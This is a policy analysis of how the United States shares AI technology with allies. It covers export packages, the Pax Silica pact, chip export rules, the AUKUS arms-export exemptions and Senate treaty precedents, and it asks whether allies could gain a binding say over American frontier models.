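| Kind of sharing | What the buyer gets | What the buyer lacks |
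|---|---|---|
| Access | Chips, models and applications, with possible help on licences and loans | Any guarantee that supply will continue |
| Part-ownership | Possibly the data centre on its own soil | Any stake in the company that owns the model |
| Joint development | Work for local firms on installation, training and maintenance | The know-how to build a frontier model |
| Binding say | The power to regulate use on its own territory | A vote on how companies train or release models |
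| Gain-sharing | Local wages and taxes on local sales | A share of the seller's profits |

Even the first package may not be delivered, because Commerce does not guarantee an export licence to the consortia it selects. Joint research depends on separate agreements, such as the US–UK technology deal that Washington paused in 2025.

A buyer may also face pressure over its own regulations. Trump ordered the secretary of state to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" rules and to analyse foreign regulations that make American products less competitive. The officials who help a country buy a model could therefore also lobby against its rules for using it.

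### Pax Silica

On 12 December 2025, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica, the American-led pact on AI supply chains, with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore (Hudson Institute, 2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next. The EU signed in June 2026, hoping for new business and better coordination among trusted partners (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August the pact had 25 signatories, according to the technology think tank ITIF (2026).

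The Philippines expects to sign by the end of 2026. It has offered a 4,000-acre site for electronics factories, and the plan has raised fears that farming and fishing communities will lose their homes (*Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing*, 2026).

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The EU and the Netherlands, the home of ASML, did not sign.

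The ten agreed that they should stop hostile powers from stealing technology that would give them a military or economic advantage, and guard the ports, power supplies and data networks that AI supply chains depend on. They also plan five working groups, on regulation, the use of AI in key industries, supply chains, industrial hubs and security.

The declaration gives members no claim on American models. Its signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but do not promise to supply any. The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties.

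Allies may still find the pact useful. Israeli officials describe its aim as "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which members cooperate to protect their technology and rely less on outside suppliers, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. Those suppliers could be Chinese or American. An ally could also use the security working group to ask for warning before another cut-off, though Washington would not have to agree.

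### How chip rules rank allies

On 16 November 2026, the day after Singapore signed the declaration, the Commerce Department named it as a country from which American chips were especially likely to leak. The previous administration had also left Singapore out of its favoured tier.

President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, the chip rule of January 2025, put 18 allies and partners in its top tier: Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain and 11 other European countries. It capped purchases by other countries, including Israel and Singapore, which later helped to found Pax Silica. It barred a bottom tier, including China and Russia, from buying advanced chips.

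The AI Diffusion Rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, with easier terms for companies from the top tier. Commerce gave up on the rule in May 2025 but did not formally rescind it until November 2026.

Commerce's new rule deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent American chips in data centres abroad. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The threshold is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent. If a data centre will not give enough information about its customers, Commerce presumes that the supplier knows it needs a licence. The rule applies to data centres in Frankfurt or Osaka as much as to those in Malaysia.

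Commerce also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if the buyer has no connection to China.

| Country | Status | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Ally | No cap | No general licence requirement |
| Poland | Ally | Capped | No general licence requirement |
| Thailand | Ally | Capped | Licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers |
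| Singapore | Partner | Capped | Licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers |
| United Arab Emirates | Partner | Capped | Licence with approval presumed, and none for certain approved buyers |

The new rule treats Poland better than Biden's did, but it does not favour allies as a group. Thailand is an ally, yet its companies face a stricter process than those in the United Arab Emirates. An American-owned firm in Bangkok can avoid the licence by meeting reporting requirements, but a Thai competitor there cannot.

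The concern about leaks had some basis. American agencies were investigating Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Singapore and Malaysia had opened their own inquiries, and Malaysia said it would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. But both governments learned how the new system would treat them from a rule that American officials wrote. They have 60 days to comment on it, like any company or member of the public.

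### Can Washington switch it off?

Macron's warning at Evian, that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off, applies to some layers of the AI stack more than others. A model that runs on its developer's servers can become unavailable within hours, as Fable 5 did in June 2026. Chips already installed in a German data centre would keep working, although Washington could stop replacements and software updates. Open-weight models, which developers publish for others to download, would also keep working because the buyer has a copy. The Commerce Department accepts open-weight models in its export packages, so an ally worried about a cut-off could request one, but the strongest American models are closed.

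Japan Today reported that the European Commission has planned AI "gigafactories", large computing centres that would give Europe its own computing power. The Commission has also proposed laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies and reduce reliance on American ones. Critics told Reuters that Europe remained years behind. ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025. South Korea chose five teams that year to build Korean models.

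These efforts will still leave allies dependent on American chips. The gigafactories will need huge numbers of advanced processors, and Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply South Korea with more than 260,000. American chipmakers can profit from an ally's attempt to replace American models, so Sacks's argument could hold for chips even if it failed for models.

European officials also kept using American models. In July 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU could use GPT-5.5-Cyber while it negotiated for access to Mythos, according to Axios. Commerce could restrict that OpenAI model too.

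### Do sales reduce the demand for a say?

In the short run, exports seem to replace shared control. European leaders responded to the June cut-off by asking for access rather than a share of control, and Fable 5's return met most of their immediate need. The menu is too new to have changed anyone's view.

Over a longer period, exports will probably increase the demand for shared control. A ministry that uses an American model to draft letters can manage without it for 18 days. A country that runs its hospitals or power grid on one would have far more to lose and would want some control over decisions about access. The United Arab Emirates, an early example, is among the largest and most favoured foreign buyers, yet its assistant foreign minister asked for partners to help design controls.

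Helping to design controls would give partners much less power than a veto over how OpenAI trains its models. Other heavy users would probably start with similar requests, such as advance notice, published reasons and a way to appeal. How much more they ask for depends largely on Washington. If it supplies them reliably for several years, most may be content to remain customers. A second cut-off would affect countries that had come to depend on American AI much more than they did in June 2026, and they would be harder to persuade that buying it was enough.

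## Why did AUKUS win bipartisan exemptions from US arms-export rules?

AUKUS is a defence pact that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced on 15 September 2021. It is the clearest recent case of Congress making it easier for allies to obtain American military technology and develop it jointly with Americans. Both parties supported it, and it survived the change of president in 2025.

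Pillar I of the pact will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Australia is due to buy three to five American Virginia-class boats by the 2030s and then build a new class with British and American help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Australia Relations* (2026). Pillar II covers joint work on other military technology. *AUKUS Pillar 2* (Parrish and Nicastro, 2023) lists eight working groups, including one on artificial intelligence and autonomy.

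### Licensing before AUKUS

ITAR normally requires a State Department licence even for exports to close allies. The United States had already tried to loosen this rule for Britain and Australia. Treaties that took effect in 2012 and 2013 let approved companies trade some items without licences, but they excluded many others and covered fewer items after the Obama administration moved some to the Commerce Department's control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2024).

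The president could also exempt a whole country if it signed a binding agreement and had export controls "at least comparable" to America's. Canada did not have to meet this test because it already had its own exemption.

ITAR does not apply when the US government sells equipment to another government. A State Department official testified in 2023 that the "vast majority" of defence trade with Australia went through such sales. Licences were therefore less of an obstacle to allies buying finished weapons than to engineers at different companies trying to design them together.

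### What Congress changed

Congress put the main AUKUS provisions into the defence act for fiscal 2024, which President Biden signed in December 2023. Summaries by the law firm Baker McKenzie and by Inside Defense cover three of the main changes, and the submarine sale was the fourth:

- Australia and Britain would be exempt from many ITAR licences once the president certified that their export controls were comparable to America's.
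- The State Department would process the remaining licences faster, for Canada as well.
- Australian and British companies would count as "domestic sources" under the Defense Production Act, which lets the Pentagon finance factories.
- The president could sell Australia three Virginia-class submarines.

Supporters of AUKUS worried about the certification. *Is the FY24 NDAA a missed opportunity for AUKUS technology sharing*, a 2023 opinion article in Defense News, complained that Congress had kept the old comparability test and so left the outcome to a "historically reluctant export control bureaucracy". The critics were right to expect a delay. In April 2024 the State Department told Congress that it could not yet certify either country, but it certified both only four months later, on 15 August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

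Australia and Britain had changed their own rules in the meantime. Australia passed the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024, with new offences that took effect in March 2025, and Britain issued a general licence for trade with its AUKUS partners, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces first Pillar II signature project*. An Australian engineer who gives controlled designs to a Chinese colleague in the same laboratory without a permit may now be committing a crime. Both countries also exempted American companies from many of their own controls, so American companies benefit too. But American law was always the standard of comparison, and the allies had to tighten their laws.

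### Who can use the exemption

The State Department published its final version of the exemption in the Federal Register (2025) on 30 December. A company can send an item without a licence if the transfer meets five conditions:

1. It takes place within or between the territories of the three countries.
2. Everyone involved is an American company registered with the State Department, a national government body of one of the three countries, or an "Authorized User", which is a British or Australian organisation that the governments have vetted.
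3. The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.
4. The transfer falls below the value at which the department must notify Congress, and does not involve making major weapons abroad.
5. The sender attaches the usual notice restricting where the item may go next.

The exemption does not cover a transfer if any participant is unapproved. For example, if an American sensor company and an Australian drone maker work with a small London software firm that has not enrolled, the transfers that include the London firm need a licence or some other authorisation.

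More than 700 British and Australian organisations had become Authorized Users by the end of 2025. In December 2025, the State Department also widened the exemption so that contractors can move equipment while supporting the three countries' forces abroad. The defence act for fiscal 2026 had gone further by removing the duty to notify Congress of exempt transfers, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department's rule appeared twelve days after Trump signed the act but still included the value limit, which the department described as a legal requirement, so the regulation seems to have lagged behind the statute.

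### How the exclusions treat AI

Items on the Excluded Technology List, including the F-22 fighter, cluster munitions and many missile technologies, still need a licence or another form of approval. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain and estimated that the list would have excluded about 18% of them from the exemption. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average.

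The list of technologies excluded from the AUKUS exemption has no entry for AI. ITAR generally controls military software according to the weapon it serves, so the AI in a drone faces much the same rules as the drone's other parts. The U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) shows that officials dropped two restrictions from their draft that would have hurt AI projects. One excluded source code in general. The other affected flight-control systems for uncrewed aircraft, in a category that covers software for flying drones as a swarm.

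Other entries on the list affect AI indirectly. They exclude classified electronic systems for intelligence work from the exemption, as well as sonar arrays that detect and track submarines and technical data directly related to those arrays. If the three navies pooled sonar recordings to train a model that finds submarines, their contractors probably could not use the exemption. They might still use a separate exemption for projects under a government-to-government agreement. The State Department pointed to that exemption when it refused to shorten the list's entry on submarine technology.

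The exemption does not cover commercial frontier models, because they are not on the munitions list. The Commerce Department controls them, and in April 2024 it removed many licence requirements for exporting civilian goods with military uses to Australia and Britain. Both countries were still subject to the June 2026 cut-off. AUKUS is more useful to an American AI company that wants to work with British or Australian engineers to adapt a model for a weapon than to an Australian bank that wants to subscribe to a model.

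### Votes, sponsors and submarines

The exemption never had a separate floor vote. It was part of the defence act for fiscal 2024, which also covered military pay, weapons and surveillance law, and which passed the Senate by 87 to 13 and the House by 310 to 118.

AUKUS had sponsors in both parties. In 2023 Jim Risch, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, proposed a bill that would have given Australia, Britain and Canada open arms-export licences. In the House, Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill to authorise the submarine sale. Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat whose district includes the Electric Boat submarine yard, was another leading supporter.

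The main Republican objection was that selling submarines without a plan to replace them would weaken the American fleet. Senators Roger Wicker and Susan Collins led 25 Republican lawmakers in a letter to Biden making this argument in July 2023. Wicker, whose state has a large shipyard, held up the sale that summer while he pressed for more money for the submarine industry. Biden asked for $3.4 billion for submarine production in October, and Congress approved about that much the following April.

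The United States did have a shortage of submarines. The Navy ordered two Virginia-class boats a year from fiscal 2011 to 2024 and one in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026), but shipyards have delivered only about 1.2 a year. Admiral Daryl Caudle told the Senate in July 2025 that output would have to double to meet the AUKUS commitments.

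Australia is helping to pay for the increase. In 2023 it pledged $3 billion to the American submarine industry over five years. It paid $500 million in February 2025, $525 million in July and about $1 billion in December, roughly two-thirds of the pledge.

These payments fit the America First demand that allies pay for what they get, but Australia has no firm guarantee that it will receive the submarines. Under the 2023 law, the president must certify at least 270 days before the first transfer that the transfer will not weaken American undersea forces. A president in the early 2030s could decline to certify this after Australia had paid in full. Australia also gets no shares in the shipyards it is helping to expand.

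### The Colby review

In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a 30-day review, run by Elbridge Colby, of whether AUKUS suited an "America First" foreign policy. Submarines were the obvious problem for a prioritizer like Colby, since each one sold to Australia would leave the US Navy with one fewer.

The review took about six months. Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, joined three colleagues in a letter to Hegseth supporting the pact. In October, before the review ended, Trump told the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that AUKUS was "full steam ahead". The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* (2025) records that defence ministers repeated the phrase in December.

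The Pentagon has not published the recommendations. Courtney said the authority to sell three submarines would remain intact, but the effect on Pillar II is less clear. In February 2026, the United States Studies Centre's *Is AUKUS Pillar II a solution in need of a problem?* noted how little information had come out about Pillar II and relayed experts' concerns that it covered too many technologies.

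It is hard to know how much the review itself contributed, because Trump endorsed AUKUS before it finished. That September, witnesses before the House of Commons Defence Committee (2025) had advised the partners to present the pact in America First terms and give Trump political ownership of it. Australia's payments probably made that easier. The episode also showed that a new administration can put AUKUS under review even though the exemption rests on a statute, and a later Pentagon could do so again.

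### What Pillar II has delivered

Pillar II's best-known AI projects were announced before the ITAR exemption took effect. In an April 2023 trial in England, the three countries' drones worked together to find military targets, and engineers retrained the AI models during flight and exchanged them between countries. In December 2023 their defence ministers announced plans to use common AI algorithms on P-8 patrol aircraft to analyse sound from each other's submarine-detecting buoys. Governments could already share military AI when they agreed on a project, and the exemption was meant to help companies do so more routinely.

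The partners announced their first "signature project" on 30 May 2026, almost five years after the pact began. It covers payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, and delivery is due to start in 2027, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). Such vehicles rely on autonomy software, but none of the announced projects involves training a frontier model.

Part of the project may fall outside the exemption because the Excluded Technology List covers know-how and design methods for classified payloads on undersea vessels. The most sensitive work will therefore probably need a licence or a government agreement. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* reports that the ministers also promised to widen licence-free trade.

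A month before the project was made public, the British House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) called progress on Pillar II "inadequate" and found that the pillar was "rapidly losing credibility". The committee wanted the three governments to agree on priority programmes and to stop planning for new members until they had results.

Companies have complained too. Fred Thomas, a Labour MP on the committee, said in September 2025 that officials were proud of the ITAR reforms but that industry's view was "we still cannot really do anything" (Export Compliance Daily, *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears*, 2025). The engineering company Mott MacDonald told the committee about staff who lose their security clearance when they go to support an AUKUS partner and must reapply when they return. This could badly slow an AI project, since a few specialists hold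 much of the know-how.

The State Department's figures suggest that the system is working, while the companies' accounts suggest otherwise, but both may be accurate. The department reported enrolled organisations and processing times, neither of which measures how much technology has moved. A large arms manufacturer with its own compliance office can enrol easily, but the committee found weak uptake among smaller British firms, a group that would include many AI start-ups.

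### Why it passed, and why others lack it

The usual explanations for AUKUS's success are that its members are few and trusted, they all worry about China, Australia pays, the money supports American jobs, and no American gives up command. Canada, Japan and South Korea each have some of these advantages, so they are useful tests of these explanations.

| | Canada | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
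| Member of the Five Eyes intelligence group | Yes | No | No |
| Worried about China | Partly | Strongly | Partly, but North Korea comes first |
| Money promised to American industry | Nothing comparable | $550 billion, in many sectors | $350 billion, including $150 billion for shipbuilding |
| Asks for command over American forces | No | No | No |
| Treatment under ITAR | Own exemption for some unclassified items, and fast licences | Mostly ordinary licences, with broader permits for some large projects | Mostly ordinary licences |

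Payment was neither necessary nor sufficient for an ITAR exemption. Canada has one without having made a payment like Australia's, and South Korea has promised far more to American shipbuilding without getting one. South Korea's money may have helped it in another way. In October 2025, a day after the two countries settled their trade terms, Trump said that South Korea could build nuclear-powered submarines. This was only a president's promise, and carrying it out would require new agreements on nuclear fuel.

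A shared adversary was not enough to win an exemption either. Japan lies much closer to China than Britain does, and the AUKUS partners have shown interest in working with it on Pillar II, but it is still not exempt. Its security-clearance system for sensitive economic and technical information took effect only in 2025, so American officials had less assurance that Japanese companies would protect secrets.

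Trust in a partner's controls better explains the bipartisan support for the AUKUS exemptions. In 1999 the State Department narrowed Canada's exemption after American weapons technology passed through Canada without permission, and it widened the exemption again in 2001 after Canada tightened its rules. Congress asked Australia and Britain for the same reassurance about their controls. It had also made the 1958 atomic agreement with Britain conditional on Britain first meeting a requirement.

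Trust alone cannot explain the exemptions, because Canada also has intelligence ties to the United States and still lacks the AUKUS exemption, which also covers some classified items. When a commenter asked the State Department to add Canada, the department replied that Congress had not included Canada in that part of the law. AUKUS gave Australia and Britain a named pact, announced by three heads of government, that members of Congress could write into a bill. An ally without such a pact would need a sponsor willing to make the case from the beginning.

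The ITAR exemption had fewer opponents than the submarine sale because it cost the Treasury little and let American companies sell more. Jobs and payment mattered more to the submarine sale, which Senator Roger Wicker could delay to seek more funding.

None of the five allies was asking for command over American weapons, so the issue did not distinguish Australia and Britain from the other three. The absence of such a demand may still have been essential to winning the exemptions. Congress's reaction in 1947 to Britain's atomic veto suggests that a clause giving Canberra a vote over American weapons would have turned a popular bill into a disputed one.

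### What AUKUS shares

AUKUS mainly supports joint development, and it gives allies easier access to American military technology. It does not give them part-ownership of American companies or a share of profits, so an Australian firm earns only what its own contracts pay.

The pact also gives no ally a binding say over American technology. The State Department decides what goes on its Excluded Technology List, and the partners it consults cannot veto a change. Washington keeps control over what its allies make with American help. If a Melbourne company uses American designs obtained under the exemption to build a targeting system, the system remains subject to ITAR, and the company needs American permission to sell it to Japan.

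## Would the Senate approve a treaty that gave allies a binding say?

No president has sent the Senate a treaty on AI. The Biden administration signed a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights in September 2024 but never submitted it. The closest evidence is how senators have treated treaties on other subjects, especially those that gave foreigners some power over Americans.

### Counting to two-thirds

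The Senate approves a treaty before the president ratifies it, so he can still drop it after the vote. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators present and voting (Congressional Research Service, *Senate Consideration of Treaties*, 2026). Alaska certified Peltola's win on 23 November (Gooding, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*, 2026), so the 56 Democrats will need 11 Republicans to reach 67 if every senator votes and no Democrat defects.

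Absences lower the number of votes needed. If three Republicans stayed away, 65 votes would be enough, so nine Republicans would have to join the Democrats. The Democrats could approve a treaty alone only if 16 Republicans stayed away.

Senators can attach reservations to a treaty by a simple majority, limiting what the United States accepts. Democrats could therefore vote down any reservation they disliked, but they would probably have to accept many to win the 11 Republican votes needed for approval.

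A treaty does not lapse when a Congress ends. The Foreign Relations Committee can hold one for years, so a treaty sent to the Senate in 2027 could stay pending until the Senate has more supportive members, but only the president can send it.

### Eight contested treaties

| Treaty | Senate's decision | Tally | Yes votes needed | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, which set up the League of Nations | Rejected, 19 March 1920 | 49–35 | 56 | The League might draw Americans into wars without a vote in Congress |
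| Nuclear test ban | Rejected, 13 October 1999 | 48–51 | 66 | Other countries could cheat, and old American warheads might need testing |
| Disability convention | Rejected, 4 December 2012 | 61–38 | 66 | A UN committee might interfere in American law and family life |
| Law of the sea | No vote, pending since 1994 | None | None | An international authority would control seabed mining and collect royalties |
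| NATO | Approved, 21 July 1949 | 82–13 | 64 | It might commit the United States to war and to arming Europe |
| Chemical weapons convention | Approved, 24 April 1997 | 74–26 | 67 | Inspectors could not catch every cheat, and hostile states might not join |
| New START, on nuclear weapons | Approved, 22 December 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | It might restrict American missile defences |
| Finland and Sweden's entry to NATO | Approved, 3 August 2022 | 95–1 | 64 | It would distract the United States from China |

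The failures were closer than they look. The disability convention fell five votes short, and Versailles seven.

### Foreign bodies

In three of the four failures, opponents objected mainly to an international body. Senators feared that joining the League of Nations would undermine American sovereignty, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. They most opposed a clause in the League's covenant committing members to protect one another against attack.

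Even a body with little power can attract this objection, as the disability convention shows. Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, told the Senate that "unelected bureaucratic bodies" would carry out the treaty and infringe American sovereignty. John Kerry, the Massachusetts Democrat who led the debate for supporters, replied that the UN committee could only review reports and make suggestions, and that no American court could enforce them. The exchange is in the Congressional Record's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2012). Kerry was right about the law, but 38 senators still voted no. Opponents of an AI council whose votes did bind the United States could make the same objection without exaggerating.

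The law of the sea convention resembles gain-sharing. Countries that drill for oil or gas far from their coasts would pay up to 7% of the value of what they produce, and an international authority would distribute the money, taking the needs of poorer countries into account. Negotiators rewrote the seabed rules in 1994 to meet American objections. The new text guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's governing council and, supporters said, an effective veto over where the money went. Thirty-four Republican senators still announced in 2012 that they would vote against the convention, enough to defeat it.

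The Chemical Weapons Convention is the main exception. Its inspectors can enter private American chemical plants. If another member accuses the United States of cheating, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member council vote to stop it. The Senate approved the convention with seven votes more than it needed.

### Who wrote the reservations

Reservations help explain that exception. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) noted that the Senate had attached 28 conditions covering "virtually every issue of interest and concern". According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, supporters and opponents had agreed on these conditions and dropped five others that would have stopped the president from ratifying. One condition protected Americans against unreasonable searches,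 and another barred sending chemical samples abroad for analysis.

But several of the failed treaties had reservations too. The disability treaty's resolution stated that existing American law already met every obligation, which did not win over the opponents. In 1920 the Senate voted on the Treaty of Versailles with reservations by Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader. President Wilson told Democrats to reject that version, and 23 of them voted no alongside 12 Republicans who opposed any League. The treaty would have passed if seven of those Democrats had voted for it.

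Reservations seem to work when the treaty's doubters help write them and the president accepts the result. New START followed that pattern, but it took large concessions. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, said after the 2010 midterms that he did not think the Senate could finish the treaty that year, and a Senate staffer told the Arms Control Association that the price "just went up". The Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) contains the final conditions, which required President Obama to certify that he intended to modernise or replace American missiles, bombers and submarines, and to keep developing missile defences. He also tried to reassure Mitch McConnell about missile defence, according to BASIC (2010), a security think tank. Kyl and McConnell voted no, but 13 other Republicans voted yes.

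Senators who doubted an AI treaty would ask for reservations limiting allied votes. A Republican might demand that no allied vote bind the United States when the president invokes national security. Democrats could accept that and win the 11 votes, but allies would no longer have a binding say.

### The generals, the parties and the president

Treaties that the Senate did not approve have also had military support. The Arms Control Association reported that the sitting chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and former chairmen joined a White House event for the nuclear test ban a week before the Senate rejected it. The Navy has backed the law of the sea convention for decades. More than 300 veterans' and disability groups supported the disability convention, and Bob Dole, a wounded veteran and former Republican leader, came to the Senate floor for the vote. An AI treaty that the Pentagon opposed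 would almost certainly fail, but the Pentagon's support would not be enough to pass one.

Party polarisation explains more. Only four Republicans voted for the test ban, according to USIS's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). Congressional Digest's *Senate Ratifies New START Treaty* (2010) records that all 58 Democrats and 13 Republicans backed New START. Two years later, eight Republicans voted for the disability convention. Of the 13 Republicans who backed New START, only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska will sit in the new Senate. Susan Collins of Maine, the only other one still in office, lost her seat in November, according to Financial Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026).

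Polarisation has not hurt every treaty, however. In 2022 every Democrat present and all but two Republicans voted to admit Finland and Sweden to NATO. Josh Hawley voted no, arguing that the United States should concentrate on China (The Hill, *Senate votes 95-1 to add Sweden, Finland to NATO*), and Rand Paul voted "present". Treaties that promise to defend allies have done much better than arms control or UN conventions, which could give allies some comfort.

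The NATO precedent offers limited reassurance, because the treaty gives members no control over American forces. Members decide by consensus, so each can block a joint action, but none can stop the United States from acting alone. Paul still wanted the 2022 resolution to say that the alliance's mutual defence clause does not replace Congress's power to declare war. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, thought this unnecessary because the treaty already leaves each country to act under its own constitution, according to FDD (2022), a foreign policy institute. The Senate rejected Paul's amendment by 87 votes to 10.

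The conditions that did pass are a fair guide to what senators would ask of allies in an AI treaty (Congressional Record, *Vote on Amendment No. 5191*, 2022). The president had to certify that the new members would not raise the American share of NATO's common budgets or weaken America's ability to meet its military needs outside the North Atlantic. Senators also declared that every member should spend at least 2% of GDP on defence.

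The president's party cannot explain the difference, because Democratic presidents submitted all eight treaties. Party does seem to affect the margin, though. The Senate approved Ronald Reagan's 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union by 93 to 5 and George W. Bush's 2002 arms treaty with Russia by 95 to 0. According to The Washington Times (2010), New START was the first arms deal with Russia that a Democratic administration negotiated and the Senate approved, and it received the fewest yes votes of any such pact. In *Statement on the Senate Decision To Bring the Chemical Weapons Convention to a Vote*, Clinton stressed that Reagan's administration had started the talks and George H. W. Bush's had signed the treaty.

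Trump could probably persuade 11 Republican senators more easily than a Democratic successor could, but he is much less likely to want a treaty that gives allies votes.

The best reading of the record is that senators approved treaties that either left Washington in control of its own weapons and forces or limited American freedom in ways senators had helped to write. The test ban fits less well, because opponents mainly doubted that anyone could enforce it. Its supporters also had little time to bargain over conditions, because the Senate rejected it less than two weeks after scheduling the vote.

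### The Bricker Amendment

In 1954 the Senate nearly passed a constitutional amendment restricting the president's power to make agreements with foreign governments. John Bricker, an Ohio Republican, proposed it because he feared that UN human rights treaties would override American law and that presidents would make more deals like the one at Yalta in 1945, where Roosevelt made concessions to Stalin. President Eisenhower, a fellow Republican, fought the amendment, and the Senate rejected Bricker's version on 25 February by 50 votes to 42.

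The next day the Senate voted on a milder text by Walter George, a Georgia Democrat. It would have required an act of Congress before an agreement that a president made without the Senate could take effect as domestic law. The vote was 60 to 31, one vote short of two-thirds. The House and three-quarters of the states would still have had to approve it.

Sixty senators from both parties voted for a version of Bricker's amendment, though his cause is sometimes remembered as a fringe one. The vote came weeks before Churchill revealed that Roosevelt had secretly given Britain a veto over the use of the atomic bomb.

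Congress later settled for being informed of international agreements that do not go to the Senate as treaties. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the State Department to send Congress the text of these agreements, and in 2022 Congress extended the requirement to important non-binding ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). GAO, Congress's auditing agency, has recommended ways for the department to report more promptly and completely. A president who promised Britain a veto over AI today would have to tell Congress, but the report might be late.

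### Ways around the two-thirds rule

| Route | What it takes to pass | How the next president can end it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators, if all vote | By giving notice, if courts accept that he needs no vote in Congress | The Open Skies treaty on surveillance flights, approved in 1993, which Trump left in 2020 |
| Statute | Both houses, usually with 60 senators, and the president's signature | He cannot repeal it alone, but he can weaken it in practice | US membership of the World Trade Organization, approved in 1994 |
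| President's own agreement | The president's decision | By his own decision | The Paris climate agreement, which Obama joined in 2016 |
| Non-binding pledge | A joint statement | By ignoring it | The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Trump left in 2018 |

A treaty is by far the hardest of these to pass, but not much harder to leave than the others. Presidents claim the power to withdraw alone, and the Justice Department said in a 2020 opinion that they can do so even where Congress has tried to restrict them, according to Brookings. A president who tried to leave NATO alone would test that claim, because a law forbids leaving without Congress's approval. An ally that wanted a durable promise would need both a treaty and a similar law, and even then a court might side with the president.

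The Paris agreement, by contrast, was easy to join and to leave. Trump took the United States out in 2020, Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in 2026. Pledges such as the technology deal with Britain are even easier to make and drop, and most of the AI agreements Washington has signed with allies are pledges of this kind. Congress occasionally objects when a president acts alone. After the Biden administration signed a trade agreement with Taiwan on its own authority in 2023, Congress passed a law that approved the deal and demanded to see drafts of later ones.

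An agreement passed by statute is the option most worth considering for allies who want binding votes. The World Trade Organization can rule against American trade measures, and Congress accepted this in 1994 by 288 votes to 146 in the House and 76 to 24 in the Senate. The arrangement was acceptable partly because a ruling cannot change American law and only allows the winning country to retaliate with tariffs. An AI agreement could copy that design, so that a country could release a model over its partners' objections but would face a penalty.

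The World Trade Organisation's later history is less encouraging. During Trump's first term, American officials refused to approve new judges for its appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few to hear cases. The Biden administration kept blocking appointments. The United States was thus able to escape the organisation's rulings without repealing the 1994 law or leaving.

A statute can also authorise agreements in advance. Some laws let an agreement take effect after a waiting period unless Congress passes a resolution to block it, while others require Congress to vote for it first (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The 1958 atomic agreement with Britain followed the first model, which helps allies because opponents must assemble the votes to block an agreement.

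### Three sample AI agreements

Two-thirds of the Senate might well approve a treaty that promised Britain, Japan and Australia 60 days' notice before the United States cut off their access to a frontier model. It would give no foreign body power over Americans, and several Democratic senators have already asked for more predictable access. But senators would almost certainly add an exception for national security. If the president alone judged when that exception applied, he could have issued the June 2026 directive without breaking the treaty. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would need fewer votes and could protect allies better.

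Joint development has a direct precedent in the treaties on defence trade with Britain and Australia. George W. Bush's administration signed them in 2007, and the Senate approved them in September 2010 without a recorded vote. A treaty under which the three countries jointly trained a submarine-detection model and shared the cost would raise much the same questions about leaks and third countries as those treaties did. Senators could attach the cost conditions they used for Finland and Sweden. The treaty could probably pass, but a similar three-year wait would be a serious handicap because AI would be very different by then.

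If the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia and Canada each had one vote on whether a company could release a model above an agreed level of capability, the four allies could outvote Washington on an American company's product. Inhofe's objection would apply in full, and none of the Republican camps on foreign policy has shown any interest in such a concession. Some Democrats would also oppose the treaty, particularly those whose states depend on the industry. It would probably get fewer than 60 votes.

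The consequences of a failed vote matter more than the voting rule, so requiring unanimity would not help by itself. If a company could not release the model until all five countries agreed, each ally would have a veto over American firms. If each country could act on its own after a failed vote, an ally could refuse to take part but could not stop the release. That arrangement would resemble NATO, and senators might accept it.

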